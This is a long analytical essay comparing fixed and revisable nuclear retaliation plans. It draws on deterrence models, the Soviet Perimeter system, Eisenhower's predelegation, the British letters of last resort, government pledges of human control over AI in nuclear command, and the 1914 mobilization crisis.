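The formula counts the same harm from an attack under both plans, which favors fixed plans. If deterrence fails, a fixed plan always delivers its full response, and the enemy may answer that as well. A revisable plan allows the two sides to stop early. If stopping early would avoid a share *s* of the harm on average, the right side of the inequality grows by *a*₀*sD*. If *a*₀ is 0.5 percent and *s* is one fifth (both invented), the extra term is 0.001*D*, which cancels the whole deterrent gain in the example even without counting false alarms.

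Other omissions favour fixed plans. People who can stop a response to a false alarm can also stop a response to a real attack. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) includes this among the arguments for automation, since an attacker's first strike is more likely to succeed if the warning system misses it. Delay can be as harmful as error, because a correct decision may be of little use to a president who has already lost the missiles. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which models warning systems, similarly treats an alert that comes too late to be useful as a kind of missed alert.

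An opponent can exploit this hesitation by sending contradictory signals or insincerely offering talks just before striking. If the chance to do so makes the opponent more willing to attack, *a*₀ already includes that effect. But the formula doesn't count the forces and cities the defender loses while its leaders are still arguing.

Those losses matter less to a state with a secure second-strike force. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that American officials worried most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack because they doubted their early-warning systems would detect it.

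Yearly averages also hide the difference between quiet years and crises. In a crisis, an adversary has more reason to feed false data to the sensors, which would raise *f*, and frightened officers may be more likely to believe a warning, which would lower *c*. The product *cf* could rise or fall, so a comparison based on peacetime figures may be badly wrong in a crisis.

### Whether the power to revise invites a test

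Defenders of fixed plans reply that an enemy who knows a president can hold back has a reason to find out whether the president will. The enemy can start with a small attack and follow it with a larger one if nothing happens, or seize what it wants and immediately propose a ceasefire. Each time the government holds back, they argue, its next threat becomes a little less believable. Even Orlando, who opposes letting AI make launch decisions, thinks attackers are less likely to act if they suspect an automatic response, free of conscience or hesitation.

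As in the game of chicken, though, a response can deter without being certain. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, Aambø (2026) considers an adversary who gains *B* if nobody retaliates and loses *C* if somebody does. If *R* is the chance of retaliation, the adversary's average gain from attacking is (1 − *R*)*B* − *RC*, which is positive only when *R* is below *B*/(*B* + *C*). With a hypothetical gain of 10 and loss of 90, that threshold is 10 percent. A president with a 20 percent chance of retaliating would already deter this adversary, and a machine that made retaliation certain would not deter it any further.

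Aambø writes about an alliance whose members vote on whether to retaliate, but the arithmetic applies wherever several people have to agree. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of four people votes to retaliate 90 percent of the time after a real attack and 10 percent of the time when there has been no attack.

| Votes needed | Retaliation after a real attack | Retaliation when there was no attack |
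|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 99.99% | 34% |
| 2 of 4 | 99.6% | 5% |
| 3 of 4 | 95% | 0.4% |
| 4 of 4 | 66% | 0.01% |

Requiring three votes instead of one makes a mistaken launch about ninety times less likely, while leaving the chance of real retaliation far above the 10 percent that would deter the enemy. In Aambø's simulations of a four-member alliance, a majority rule usually struck the best balance, and giving the decision to one member did worst. In the model, the members judge independently, which Aambø admits is highly unlikely. Four officers looking at the same faulty screen may all make the same mistake, in which case requiring more votes would not help.

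An enemy can still test a fixed plan by using salami tactics below the trigger, and if the trigger is published, the enemy knows exactly how far it can go. Outsiders can also exploit a fixed plan. Horowitz and colleagues describe "catalytic" escalation, in which a third party sets two rivals against each other, for instance by hacking one side's autonomous weapons and turning them on the other. A president can at least ask who was really behind an attack before responding.

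Depp and Scharre would deal with hesitation by strengthening the second-strike force. If a president's submarines are safe at sea, an enemy that attacks may face delayed retaliation, but it cannot count on escaping retaliation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly predicts that states will take fewer dangerous risks with AI the more they trust their second strike. It also notes that leaders generally want to avoid limiting their choices about escalation.

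This preference extends beyond supporters of arms control. Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, judged in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. In November 2024, China and the United States publicly agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call a valuable first step. Neither government seems to have feared that the agreement would invite an attack.

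But both governments have large arsenals and submarines to fall back on. The worry about testing is more serious for a state whose threats an enemy has good reason to doubt, either because the state's arsenal is small and easy to destroy or because it has promised to risk its own cities for an ally. If the enemy puts the chance of retaliation at 5 percent and would be deterred only at 10 percent, a plan that raises that estimate to 10 percent could prevent a war, and *a*₀ − *a*₁ might then be large enough to outweigh the false alarms.

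## The middle position: detailed plans that a human must set in motion

The middle position tries to combine the readiness of a fixed plan with human judgment. Its weakness is that an adversary can hope the person who decides will hold back. In *The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance*, a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) advised states to threaten that they will act, because a state that says only that it may act admits that it still has a choice. If the adversary then goes ahead and the state does not act, the adversary learns what the state does when it is free to choose.

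### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling argued that a threat that war "may" follow can work, but the final decision has to be partly outside the threatener's control. The message is then "we may go to war, and even we can't be sure", because a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread move could start one. Suppose Soviet leaders see that American forces go on alert whenever Moscow puts pressure on Berlin, and that accidents are more likely during an alert. They then have a reason to leave Berlin alone even if they are certain that no president would choose a nuclear war over it. Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper toward the bottom, where a climber can slip despite his best efforts and drag down the companion roped to him.

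The risk has to be small enough that the adversary believes the defender would create it, and large enough to outweigh the adversary's gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disputed city is worth 50 to the defender and 10 to the adversary, and that each would lose 1,000 in an all-out war. Nobody would believe a promise to start that war over the city, since the defender would lose 1,000 to keep 50. But if the defender sends in troops, creating a 3 percent risk of all-out war, each side's expected loss is 30, which the defender would accept to keep the city but the adversary would not accept to gain it. Any risk between about 1 and 5 percent would work. If the city were worth 50 to both, that range would almost disappear, so the tactic favours the side that cares more.

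Creating a small risk of war, rather than promising certain war, also leaves a state better off if the threat fails. When an adversary's advance has too much momentum to stop, a state that promised certain war must either start one or lose its credibility, while a state that created a one-in-twenty risk will probably avoid war. The adversary learns little from coming through unharmed, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette is no reason to think the next round safer.

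The tactic even suits compellence, for which fixed plans work poorly. A state can start a risk of 1 percent a week and end it when the adversary complies. The cumulative risk is nearly 10 percent over ten weeks and about 41 percent over a year, so both sides have a reason to settle early.

This only partly rescues the middle position, because the deterrent effect comes from imperfect control and not from the president's freedom to decide. Schelling thought that keeping an enemy guessing about one's own preferences would look like a bluff. His ideal device was a box containing a roulette wheel, with a small chance of setting off total war on any given day. Its owner could not switch it off until the enemy gave in, which makes it a fixed plan. He even thought that making the device more automatic might make it less risky, since the enemy would have less reason to wait and see whether the owner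 lost his nerve.

In practice, he thought, no government has enough control over itself to need such a box. Its decisions in a crisis depend on who is in the room, which studies the staff has finished and who holds delegated authority. He therefore denied that any government has a "firm" plan for every contingency. A state that keeps its forces ready and leaves the launch to a person thus creates some risk without trying to. Part of that risk comes from the false alarms that defenders of revisable plans want people to catch. Better warning systems and calmer procedures would make accidental war less likely, but they would also remove some of what frightens the adversary.

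### How much discretion to leave

Economists have studied a similar choice in personal saving. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models a person who must divide money between spending now and saving for later. The person does not yet know how urgent present needs will be, which is a reason to leave the decision open, but also expects to be tempted to overspend, which is a reason to restrict it in advance. Complete freedom is best if there is no temptation, and a completely fixed budget is best if no new information will arrive. When the person faces both temptation and uncertainty, the best arrangement can lie between the two.

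Take someone with 100 to divide. Judging coolly beforehand, she would want to spend 33 now if her needs turn out to be low and 60 if they turn out to be high. When the time comes, she will want to spend 40 or 67. A rule against spending more than 60 does no harm, because it blocks only amounts that her cool judgment would never have approved. A ceiling of about 55 does better still if all levels of need in between are equally likely. It denies her some money she really needs, but it prevents more overspending. Below the ceiling she can spend as she likes. (The figures are invented, but they fit the model under one simple assumption about her preferences.)

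The best rule leaves less freedom as temptation grows relative to the range of needs that might arise, and none if temptation is strong enough. Amador and colleagues also point out that if an outsider could verify the person's needs, a contract could tie spending to them and avoid the problem. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, later corrected two of the results. They showed that the best rule can include deliberately wasting some of the money, so a plain ceiling is not always best. Halac and Yared applied a similar model to government budgets. Their reason for allowing discretion, which Schelling would have recognised, is that a fiscal constitution cannot prescribe a policy for every shock.

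In war, the unverifiable need corresponds to what a president knows about an attack but no sensor or rule can capture. If machines could establish beyond doubt that an attack was real, and a government's aims never changed, a conditional rule would do as well as a person. The ceiling corresponds to a ban on steps that no cool-headed planner would ever approve, such as destroying a country because of one unconfirmed warning. But the savings model has no adversary who looks for ways around the rule or who must be deterred by it. The result therefore can't be used to estimate how much discretion a president should have, though it does remove the presumption that a compromise must be worse than a consistent rule.

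### Perimeter

The Soviet Perimeter system divided the decision to retaliate between leaders who might soon be dead and a crew who would probably outlive them. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. If the warning system reported an attack, a duty officer at the General Staff, the military's central command, would set up a conference call, which probably had to include the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they sent a preliminary command. This opened the channels for a launch order without launching anything itself, and it allowed a reserve command post to issue that order under certain conditions.

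Thompson (2009) interviewed Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had helped build the system, and described the conditions for a launch in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. If a high official had switched the system on and its sensors then picked up signs of a nuclear explosion, it tested its links to the General Staff's war room. If a link still worked and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down, since someone was evidently still alive to give orders. If the links were dead, launch authority went to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, who might be a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer. That person could launch command missiles, which would radio orders from the air to the surviving nuclear missiles.

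*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993) describes a crew with much less to decide. Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and concluded that a small team carried out some mechanical procedures and that everything else was automatic, including forming the launch order. He also described an exercise in November 1984 in which a command rocket relayed an order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test area in Kamchatka. He wrote that in a real war the signal could bypass the local missile crews, so nobody lower down would be able to refuse.

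The documents support Yarynich on the main point. Podvig (2006), in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, published a 1985 Communist Party memorandum in which Oleg Belyakov, the head of the department for military industry, complained that a proposal for fully automated retaliation had been neglected. Leaders would have activated the system in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". Belyakov would hardly have complained if the country already had such a system. Yarynich likewise said that the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs. Podvig concludes that Soviet command never operated fully automatically, though he adds that how much freedom the reserve crew had is unknown.

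The trigger conditions and the path of the order were fixed in advance. The leaders decided whether to activate the system, and as long as they were alive and in contact, they could still decide against retaliating. Podvig thinks they might have held back even after a single nuclear explosion if they took it for an accident. If the leaders died, the bunker crew would decide, and once the command missiles sent their signal, nobody could take it back.

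It is harder to say how real the crew's choice would have been. Yarynich had insisted that the crew "can" launch, not that they must. Thompson suggested to him that a soldier alone in a bunker would simply launch if the sensors had tripped, a checklist was in front of him and everyone he knew was presumably dead. Asked what he would do himself, Yarynich said he didn't know.

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it could not have deterred the Americans much. Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that it was meant to keep nervous Soviet leaders from launching too early. The Soviet Union could wait because only a few of its weapons had to survive an attack. According to one document that Podvig cites, planners expected to lose about 85 percent of their mobile missile launchers in an attack and still destroy 80 targets in the United States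 with the rest.

### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

The United States dealt with the danger of decapitation through predelegation, or advance permission for lower commanders to use nuclear weapons in stated conditions. President Eisenhower approved an authorisation for air defence on 18 April 1956 and a broader one on 22 May 1957, according to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. Officials then spent more than two years turning the second into instructions. Burr (2001) published the text in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, though parts of it are still secret.

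The instructions distinguished between defence and retaliation. They were still essentially the same in 1964, when *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* summarised them for President Johnson and listed four emergencies. In two of these, an air or space attack on the United States and an imminent missile attack from the sea, commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting the president, but only against military targets in the air or at sea, such as approaching bombers.

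The other emergencies were attacks on the United States and on American forces abroad. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that gets secret documents released, a senior commander in either case had to "make every effort" to reach the president before using nuclear weapons, as far as he could without losing his command. If Soviet forces had struck the United States and nobody could reach the president, the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, could order an attack on Soviet territory. If Soviet forces had struck only American troops overseas, the local commander could use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces but not against the Soviet Union.

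That last limit is close to the economists' ceiling. A general in Germany was largely free to fight the army in front of him as he chose, but not to turn a battle there into a war between homelands, the step Eisenhower most wanted to keep for himself. Still, as Burr points out, the instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces abroad, so a general whose troops faced defeat by tanks alone could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

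Eisenhower reviewed the drafts himself and tightened the language so that nobody would assume the authority through accident or misinformation. He thought that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. The authority lasted only until the commander could communicate with the president or a successor.

The weak point was how a commander would know that war was the reason he couldn't reach the president. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the admiral to identify every possible means of communication in advance and to try them all. He could assume that an enemy had attacked the United States only after establishing that communication was impossible. Silence therefore counted as evidence of an attack, although a technical failure or sabotage could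 also cause it. The Perimeter system required explosions as well as silence.

The same memorandum required the admiral to warn the crews of his retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. This provision applied only to aircraft, but it allowed for a change of mind more clearly than any of the other arrangements for a dead or missing president.

The planners had thus decided in advance which kinds of attack gave a commander authority to respond and which targets he could strike. The commander still had to judge whether an attack was real and whether to answer it, and a president who regained contact could take over the decision. Presidents could also rewrite the instructions, as Johnson did in 1968. At a meeting that October, according to notes published by the National Security Archive, Defence Secretary Clark Clifford said the existing orders called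 for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States came under attack. The new version allowed a response against only one of them. Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow had called the old arrangement "dangerous", the Archive reports, and the president approved the change the next day. For some years, then, a surprise attack by one country could have led commanders to destroy another that had done nothing, even though a human would have given every order.

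Blair called predelegation an American version of the doomsday machine, with fewer gadgets and more people holding launch authority. The comparison is fair about its purpose but less so about its risks. Generals with discretion are less likely than an automatic rule to make a mechanical mistake, but any one of them could misjudge a crisis. Like Perimeter, predelegation was flawed as a deterrent because it was secret. In the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. Thompson reports that the United States did tell the Soviets about a related arrangement, the aircraft it kept in the sky from 1961 to 1990 that could send launch orders if the command centres on the ground were destroyed.

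### The British letters of last resort

Each of Britain's four nuclear-armed submarines carries a letter from the prime minister. The letters are identical and handwritten, and are kept in a safe inside another safe, according to Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*. A new prime minister writes them soon after taking office. The country's most senior civil servant has them delivered to the submarines, and the previous prime minister's letters are sent to be burnt, according to Arms Control Wonk (2007), which cites the work of the historian Peter Hennessy.

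A commander may open the letter only after concluding that the British government no longer exists. He listens for transmissions from the navy and the defence ministry, and checks whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting its morning news programme, *Today*. The waiting period is secret, but The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* mentions rumours of a few days. He then opens the letter and follows its instructions.

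The contents of the letters are not publicly known. Pollock's *Instructions to a Trident Submarine Commander in Case of Nuclear Attack* quotes a 2002 book review that lists four options: put the submarine under American command, sail to Australia, "take out Moscow", or let the commander use his own judgment. The list comes from historians and journalists. Pashby's *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains*, written as Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, reports that the Ministry of Defence said in response to a freedom-of-information request that it held no information on the options.

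The prime minister can replace the letter at any time in office, so the plan stays revisable until an attack. Once the prime minister is dead, the letter can no longer be changed. The commander then has to decide only whether the country is gone and, if the prime minister chose the fourth option, how to respond. No living superior could correct a mistake, but the commander has time. A submarine in hiding does not have to fire before an enemy missile lands, and waiting several days would rule out most of the false alarms that make short warning so dangerous.

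The letter deters differently from a president's promise to decide later. Once the prime minister has been killed, an attacker cannot change the decision through threats or bargaining, because it is already on paper. But the attacker does not know what the decision is, and a prime minister may well have written that he saw no point in revenge. Schelling thought this kind of uncertainty, about the defender's preferences, could look like a bluff. The letter probably deters anyway, since no attacker could be confident that it ordered restraint.

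### What governments have promised

Nearly all official statements about AI and nuclear weapons promise human control, but how much they promise depends on the wording. The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to "maintain a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions to "initiate and terminate nuclear weapons employment". In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former officials recalled where that sentence came from. Chris McGuire, who was at the White House in 2021, suggested ruling out AI for nuclear decisions, and Pentagon staff wondered why anyone would want to use it for that. He thinks the sentence was accepted partly because the staff had more pressing concerns. He also thinks AI belongs throughout the warning and command systems, as long as the president presses the button.

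By including the word "terminate", the United States promised more than human approval for the use of nuclear weapons. It also promised that a person, not a machine, would decide when to stop using them. It did not promise that this decision would reach the crews in time. The phrase about "informing" decisions is also demanding, because it covers the analysts who tell the president what is happening, and it may become harder to honour. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of American nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's data analysis. It also warns that greater speed may erode human oversight of the plans as well as the decisions.

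Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment in 2022. In a joint paper for that year's conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they and the United States promised "human control and involvement" in actions critical to "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". They left out any mention of termination. Britain also promised, in its defence AI strategy, to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "at all times". Taken literally, this promise comes closest to a lasting power to revise. It is hard to reconcile with the letters of last resort, which apply when no politician is left to control the weapons, unless instructions from a prime minister who has since died count as political control.

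China joined in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he would not call this an agreement, but that getting the same sentence into both governments' accounts of a meeting was a success. The sentence covers only the decision, not warning, execution or stopping. It might not even exclude a fully automatic system, because a leader who switched one on in a crisis could claim to have made the decision, subject to a condition that the machine would check. That defence would fail under the American wording of 2022, which also requires a human to take part in carrying out the decision.

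Russia has made no comparable pledge, as Schwartz and Horowitz note. It insists that a human is always in control of both Perimeter and the Poseidon torpedo, according to Clingendael Spectator's *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* (2021), but this describes existing weapons and doesn't commit Russia to keeping a human in control in the future. Russia's published doctrine has moved away from the Soviet practice of waiting for explosions before launching. The 2020 version allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were on their way, and the 2024 version extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the aim may be to make attackers less certain, and that the underlying procedures have changed little. Even so, a human could approve a launch under this doctrine minutes after a false alarm, and that approval would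 satisfy every pledge described here.

American law also deals mainly with approval and execution. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it national policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. This policy protects the steps at which officers authenticate an order and crews launch. It gives nobody a new way to withdraw the order, and because it is a statement of policy, it carries no penalty for violations.

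The Pentagon issued its main rule for autonomous weapons in general, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but they can exercise all of that judgment before launch, so this requirement does not give them a power to revise. The directive's design requirements come closer. A weapon that cannot finish its task within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request further instructions from an operator. This stopping condition is useful when the weapon strays from the plan, but not when a commander wants to change the plan after launch. The Senate committee's draft of June 2026 would cover that case if Congress passed it, because it requires a means to intervene or terminate.

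International rules are further off. *AI and Nuclear Command* (*Arms Control Today*, 2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into working safeguards. Governments meeting at the United Nations in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons (The Science Diplomat, "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty"). Experts have two years to produce a text. The governments have not decided whether it will be binding, and the United States and Russia have both resisted a binding one.

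## Did rigid war plans cause the First World War?

The best-known evidence against fixed plans comes from the summer of 1914. On 28 June an assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, Russia supported Serbia, and Germany supported Austria-Hungary. Less than six weeks later most of Europe was at war. In the popular version, politicians tried to draw back at the last moment, but their generals told them that the railway timetables made it impossible. Barbara Tuchman told it roughly this way in *The Guns of August* (1962).

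If she was right, 1914 is a strong argument for keeping plans revisable. But historians disagree about how much the plans mattered. In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues debate whether the governments were bound by their plans or had accepted the risk of war before putting them into effect.

### Mobilization by railway

Most of the men in a European army of 1914 were reservists who had done their military service and returned to civilian life until their government called them up. When mobilization began, they reported to depots, collected uniforms and rifles and joined their regiments, while officials requisitioned horses from farms. Trains then carried the completed units to assembly areas near the frontier, and they marched from there. An army could multiply its strength in two weeks this way.

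The railway line was the bottleneck. Tuchman counts 140 trains for a single German army corps of about 40,000 men, and another 140 for its supplies. If a line can take one train every ten minutes, the corps occupies it for almost a full day and its supplies for almost another. To send the corps elsewhere, a planner had to find two free days on a different line or displace the corps scheduled to use it, and also move the food, fodder and ammunition. Staffs did this work in peacetime to avoid having to do it in a crisis.

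The railways therefore made it hard to send an army in a new direction, but they did not force anyone to attack. Russia could mobilize and wait, and on 31 July the Tsar promised the Kaiser that Russian troops would do nothing provocative while talks continued. France could wait too. According to Draper's *War Planning, Mobilization and the War of Movement in 1914*, France's Plan XVII brought the army to the frontier and left the commander, General Joseph Joffre, several choices about where to attack. Joffre had more of this freedom than the government did. He told a committee after the war that leaving the operations undecided had also helped to keep civilians from interfering.

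### Why German mobilization meant an attack

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Alfred von Schlieffen, who headed its General Staff from 1891 to 1906, proposed to defeat France in about forty days, while Russia was still assembling its army, and then send the troops east by rail. The French had fortified their border with Germany, so he meant to go around the fortifications through Belgium and the Netherlands, which also had an exceptionally dense railway network. The plan depended on Germany being faster than Russia, so each day that Russia mobilized and Germany did not would use up part of the forty days.

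Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke, made the timing even tighter. He feared a long war, so he dropped the invasion of the Netherlands so that Germany could keep trading through a neutral neighbour if the British blockaded its ports. Stein (2021), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, explains that the armies then had to pass through a narrower corridor in Belgium, which meant taking the fortress city of Liège at the very start.

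To take Liège quickly, the Germans had to reach it before the Belgians manned its defences or blew up its bridges and tunnels, and the Belgians would start preparing as soon as Germany mobilized. Van Evera (1984) points out in *The Cult of the Offensive* that German units therefore had to attack immediately after the mobilization order, long before most of the army was ready. Moltke had accepted less time for diplomacy before a war in exchange for an advantage if the war was long.

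The General Staff kept the planned attack on Liège secret from the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, and possibly from Kaiser Wilhelm II. Yet Stein finds that Germany's political leaders explicitly approved the army's operational planning. Both can be true if the leaders agreed to a march through Belgium without learning how soon after mobilization it would begin, and therefore when they would lose the chance to stop it.

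### Why the Russian generals resisted a partial mobilization

The Russian government wanted to pressure Austria without provoking Germany, so on 28 July it announced that it would mobilize against Austria alone. Its generals then told the ministers that the army had no plan for a partial mobilization. General Anton Denikin later called the idea a "pure improvisation". The chief of staff, General Nikolai Yanushkevich, warned the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, that starting a partial mobilization would make a general one impossible, because it would throw the railway timetables into confusion. If Germany attacked in the meantime, Russia would be unready.

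The Russian generals may have left partial mobilization out of their plans on purpose. There is little direct evidence of their reasoning, so Van Evera infers it from their views on related matters. They expected Germany to join any war between Russia and Austria, because Bethmann had told the German parliament in 1912 that it would. They also knew that many German officers preferred to fight before Russia finished rearming. A partial mobilization would have been dangerous if they were right, and having a plan for one would have made it easier for civilians to order. Van Evera suspects that they exaggerated the practical difficulties for the same reason.

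Tsar Nicholas II still managed to change the order once. On the evening of 29 July, when the telegrams for a general mobilization were ready to go out, he received a conciliatory message from the Kaiser and reduced the order to a partial mobilization. Sazonov persuaded him the next afternoon to restore the general mobilization. According to Baron Schilling, the head of Sazonov's office, General Yanushkevich had said that he would then smash his telephone so that nobody could find him and cancel the order again.

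### From 28 July to 4 August

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. Russia announces a partial mobilization against Austria. |
| 29 July | Russia orders the partial mobilization. Germany warns that it will mobilize in reply. Britain warns Germany that it would probably enter a continental war. |
| 30 July | At about 3 a.m. Bethmann urges Austria to accept a negotiated settlement. At 6 p.m. Russia orders general mobilization. |
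| 31 July | Germany confirms the news shortly before noon, begins preliminary measures at 1 p.m. and sends ultimatums to Russia and France. |
| 1 August | Germany and France mobilize. Germany declares war on Russia. The Kaiser tries to turn the army east. |
| 2 August | German troops occupy Luxembourg. Germany demands free passage through Belgium. |
| 3 August | Belgium refuses. Germany declares war on France. |
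| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium. Britain declares war on Germany. |

Only about 19 hours passed between the Russian order for general mobilization and the first German measures in reply.

### The Kaiser's order to turn east

At about five in the afternoon on 1 August, the Kaiser signed the mobilization order. Soon afterwards a telegram came from Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London. Lichnowsky had understood the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, to be offering to keep Britain neutral and guarantee French neutrality if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser called Moltke back to the palace and told him that the whole army could now march east against Russia.

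Moltke refused. In Tuchman's account, which the blog Chicago Boyz (2018) quotes, he imagined 11,000 trains, scheduled to run at ten-minute intervals, in a hopeless tangle. He told the Kaiser that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised" and that the arrangements had taken a year to complete and, once settled, could not be altered. If the Kaiser insisted, Moltke warned, the result would be a mob of armed men in the east with nothing to eat.

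The Kaiser told Moltke, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer." The remark was cruel, because Moltke's uncle, also called Helmuth von Moltke, had won the wars that unified Germany. It was also a fair point about strategy, since in his later years the elder Moltke had planned to stay on the defensive against France and make a limited attack on Russia, which was close to what the Kaiser was asking for.

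The Kaiser did get a smaller change, a temporary halt to the invasion of Luxembourg. German troops were about to enter the country to seize its railways when he had an aide order the division at Trier directly to stop. Moltke refused to sign the written version when his staff brought it to him. One company had already crossed the border and taken a railway station, but a second party arrived within about half an hour and told the company to withdraw. Late that evening King George V telegraphed that there must have been a misunderstanding, as Britain had made no such offer. The Kaiser sent for Moltke at about eleven and told him to do as he liked, and the invasion went ahead.

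General Hermann von Staabs, who ran the army's railway division, heard about the conversation only after the war and took Moltke's answer as an insult to his department. According to Tsouras (2013), he published a book in 1925 to show that he could have moved four armies, about a million men, to the east in ten days. Germany had assigned seven armies to the west, so three would have remained to face France.

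Staabs had a reputation to defend and several years to work out a schedule, while Moltke had to answer on the spot. Still, Staabs's claim is plausible as far as the railways are concerned. The first day of mobilization was 2 August, and the main movement to the frontier began some days later, so most of the men were still at home when Moltke imagined their trains in confusion. But even if the railways could have taken them east, the General Staff no longer had a current plan for a campaign there.

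Schlieffen prepared two deployment plans every year, Draper notes, one aimed at France and one that divided the army more evenly between the two fronts. Moltke cancelled the second, eastern plan in 1913. By that autumn, according to the Open University's *What was the Schlieffen Plan?*, the staff had given up every alternative, so Germany would have to open any European war, whatever its cause, by invading its neutral neighbours in the west. Moltke was probably right when he told the Kaiser that a deployment took a year's work, but he himself had decided not to have that work done for the east.

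The historian Terence Zuber denies that the Schlieffen Plan existed. He argues that Schlieffen's planning was flexible and mainly defensive, and that his 1905 memorandum was a plea for a larger army. By Zuber's count in *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan*, the dispute had produced sixteen journal articles. Most specialists reject his view, though several now prefer to speak of a Moltke plan because Moltke changed so much. The dispute hardly affects the question of rigidity, since even if Schlieffen was as flexible as Zuber believes, the Kaiser could not use an alternative that Moltke had cancelled in 1913.

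### The argument that plans drove events

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor gave this argument its name in *War by Timetable* (1969). He thought that no great power set out to start a general war. Each made threats, hoping another would back down, and each relied on a plan that would work only if it started quickly. In his view, when the threats failed, carrying out these plans led to a general war. Taylor saw this as a warning about nuclear deterrence, which could work ninety-nine times out of a hundred and still end in catastrophe on the hundredth.

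Taylor's account needs an explanation of how a timetable could override a government's wishes. In *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War*, the political scientist Jack Levy (1986) examined more generally how an organisation's routines can lead to war. Routines can limit a government's options. Sazonov wanted to send Austria a limited warning, but the army had prepared only for a mobilization that also threatened Germany. A government in that position has to choose between doing more than it wants and doing nothing.

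A routine precaution can also look like preparation for an attack. On 25 and 26 July Russia ordered preliminary measures that would speed up a later mobilization. Berlin received the first reports early on the 26th, and by the afternoon of the 27th German intelligence had concluded that the measures were under way. The next day Moltke wrote that Germany's military situation was getting worse by the day. The Russians may have seen these measures as a sensible way to save time, but from Berlin's point of view they reduced the time that the German plan depended on.

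Routines can set deadlines for diplomacy too. German generals who had to reach Liège before the Belgians were ready could not wait for another exchange of telegrams. If politicians don't know what a routine contains, they may start it without realising how little time they will have left. German mobilization was the first stage of an invasion, but Bethmann could have treated it as a last warning to Russia, as the Russians could treat theirs.

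Van Evera traces these problems to a belief, common in every European army, that the attacker would have the advantage. Ferdinand Foch, later the commander of the Allied armies, supported it with arithmetic. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires one shot a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more shots a minute than the defenders. With rifles that fire ten times as fast, they fire 10,000 more. Foch concluded that better weapons favour the attack. But the attackers still fire only twice as many shots as the defenders, and they have to cross open ground while the defenders shoot from a trench.

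People who believed this had reason to think a small head start could decide the war. Joffre told the French cabinet that each day's delay in calling up reservists would lose France ten to twelve miles of territory. Van Evera finds that leaders generally considered a lead of one to three days important. They could expect to gain about that much by acting in secret, because rivals usually noticed signs of a major measure within 6 to 18 hours and took another day or two to respond.

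Van Evera thinks the plans were rigid because the planners expected attacks to be quick and decisive, so they prepared only the few options that looked safe under that assumption. The same expectation gave the generals more power over the politicians, since a clumsy, improvised mobilization would be disastrous if the enemy could exploit it at once. He thinks that if the Germans had understood how strong defenders were, they would have held the west, fought only in the east, and perhaps kept the war out of western Europe.

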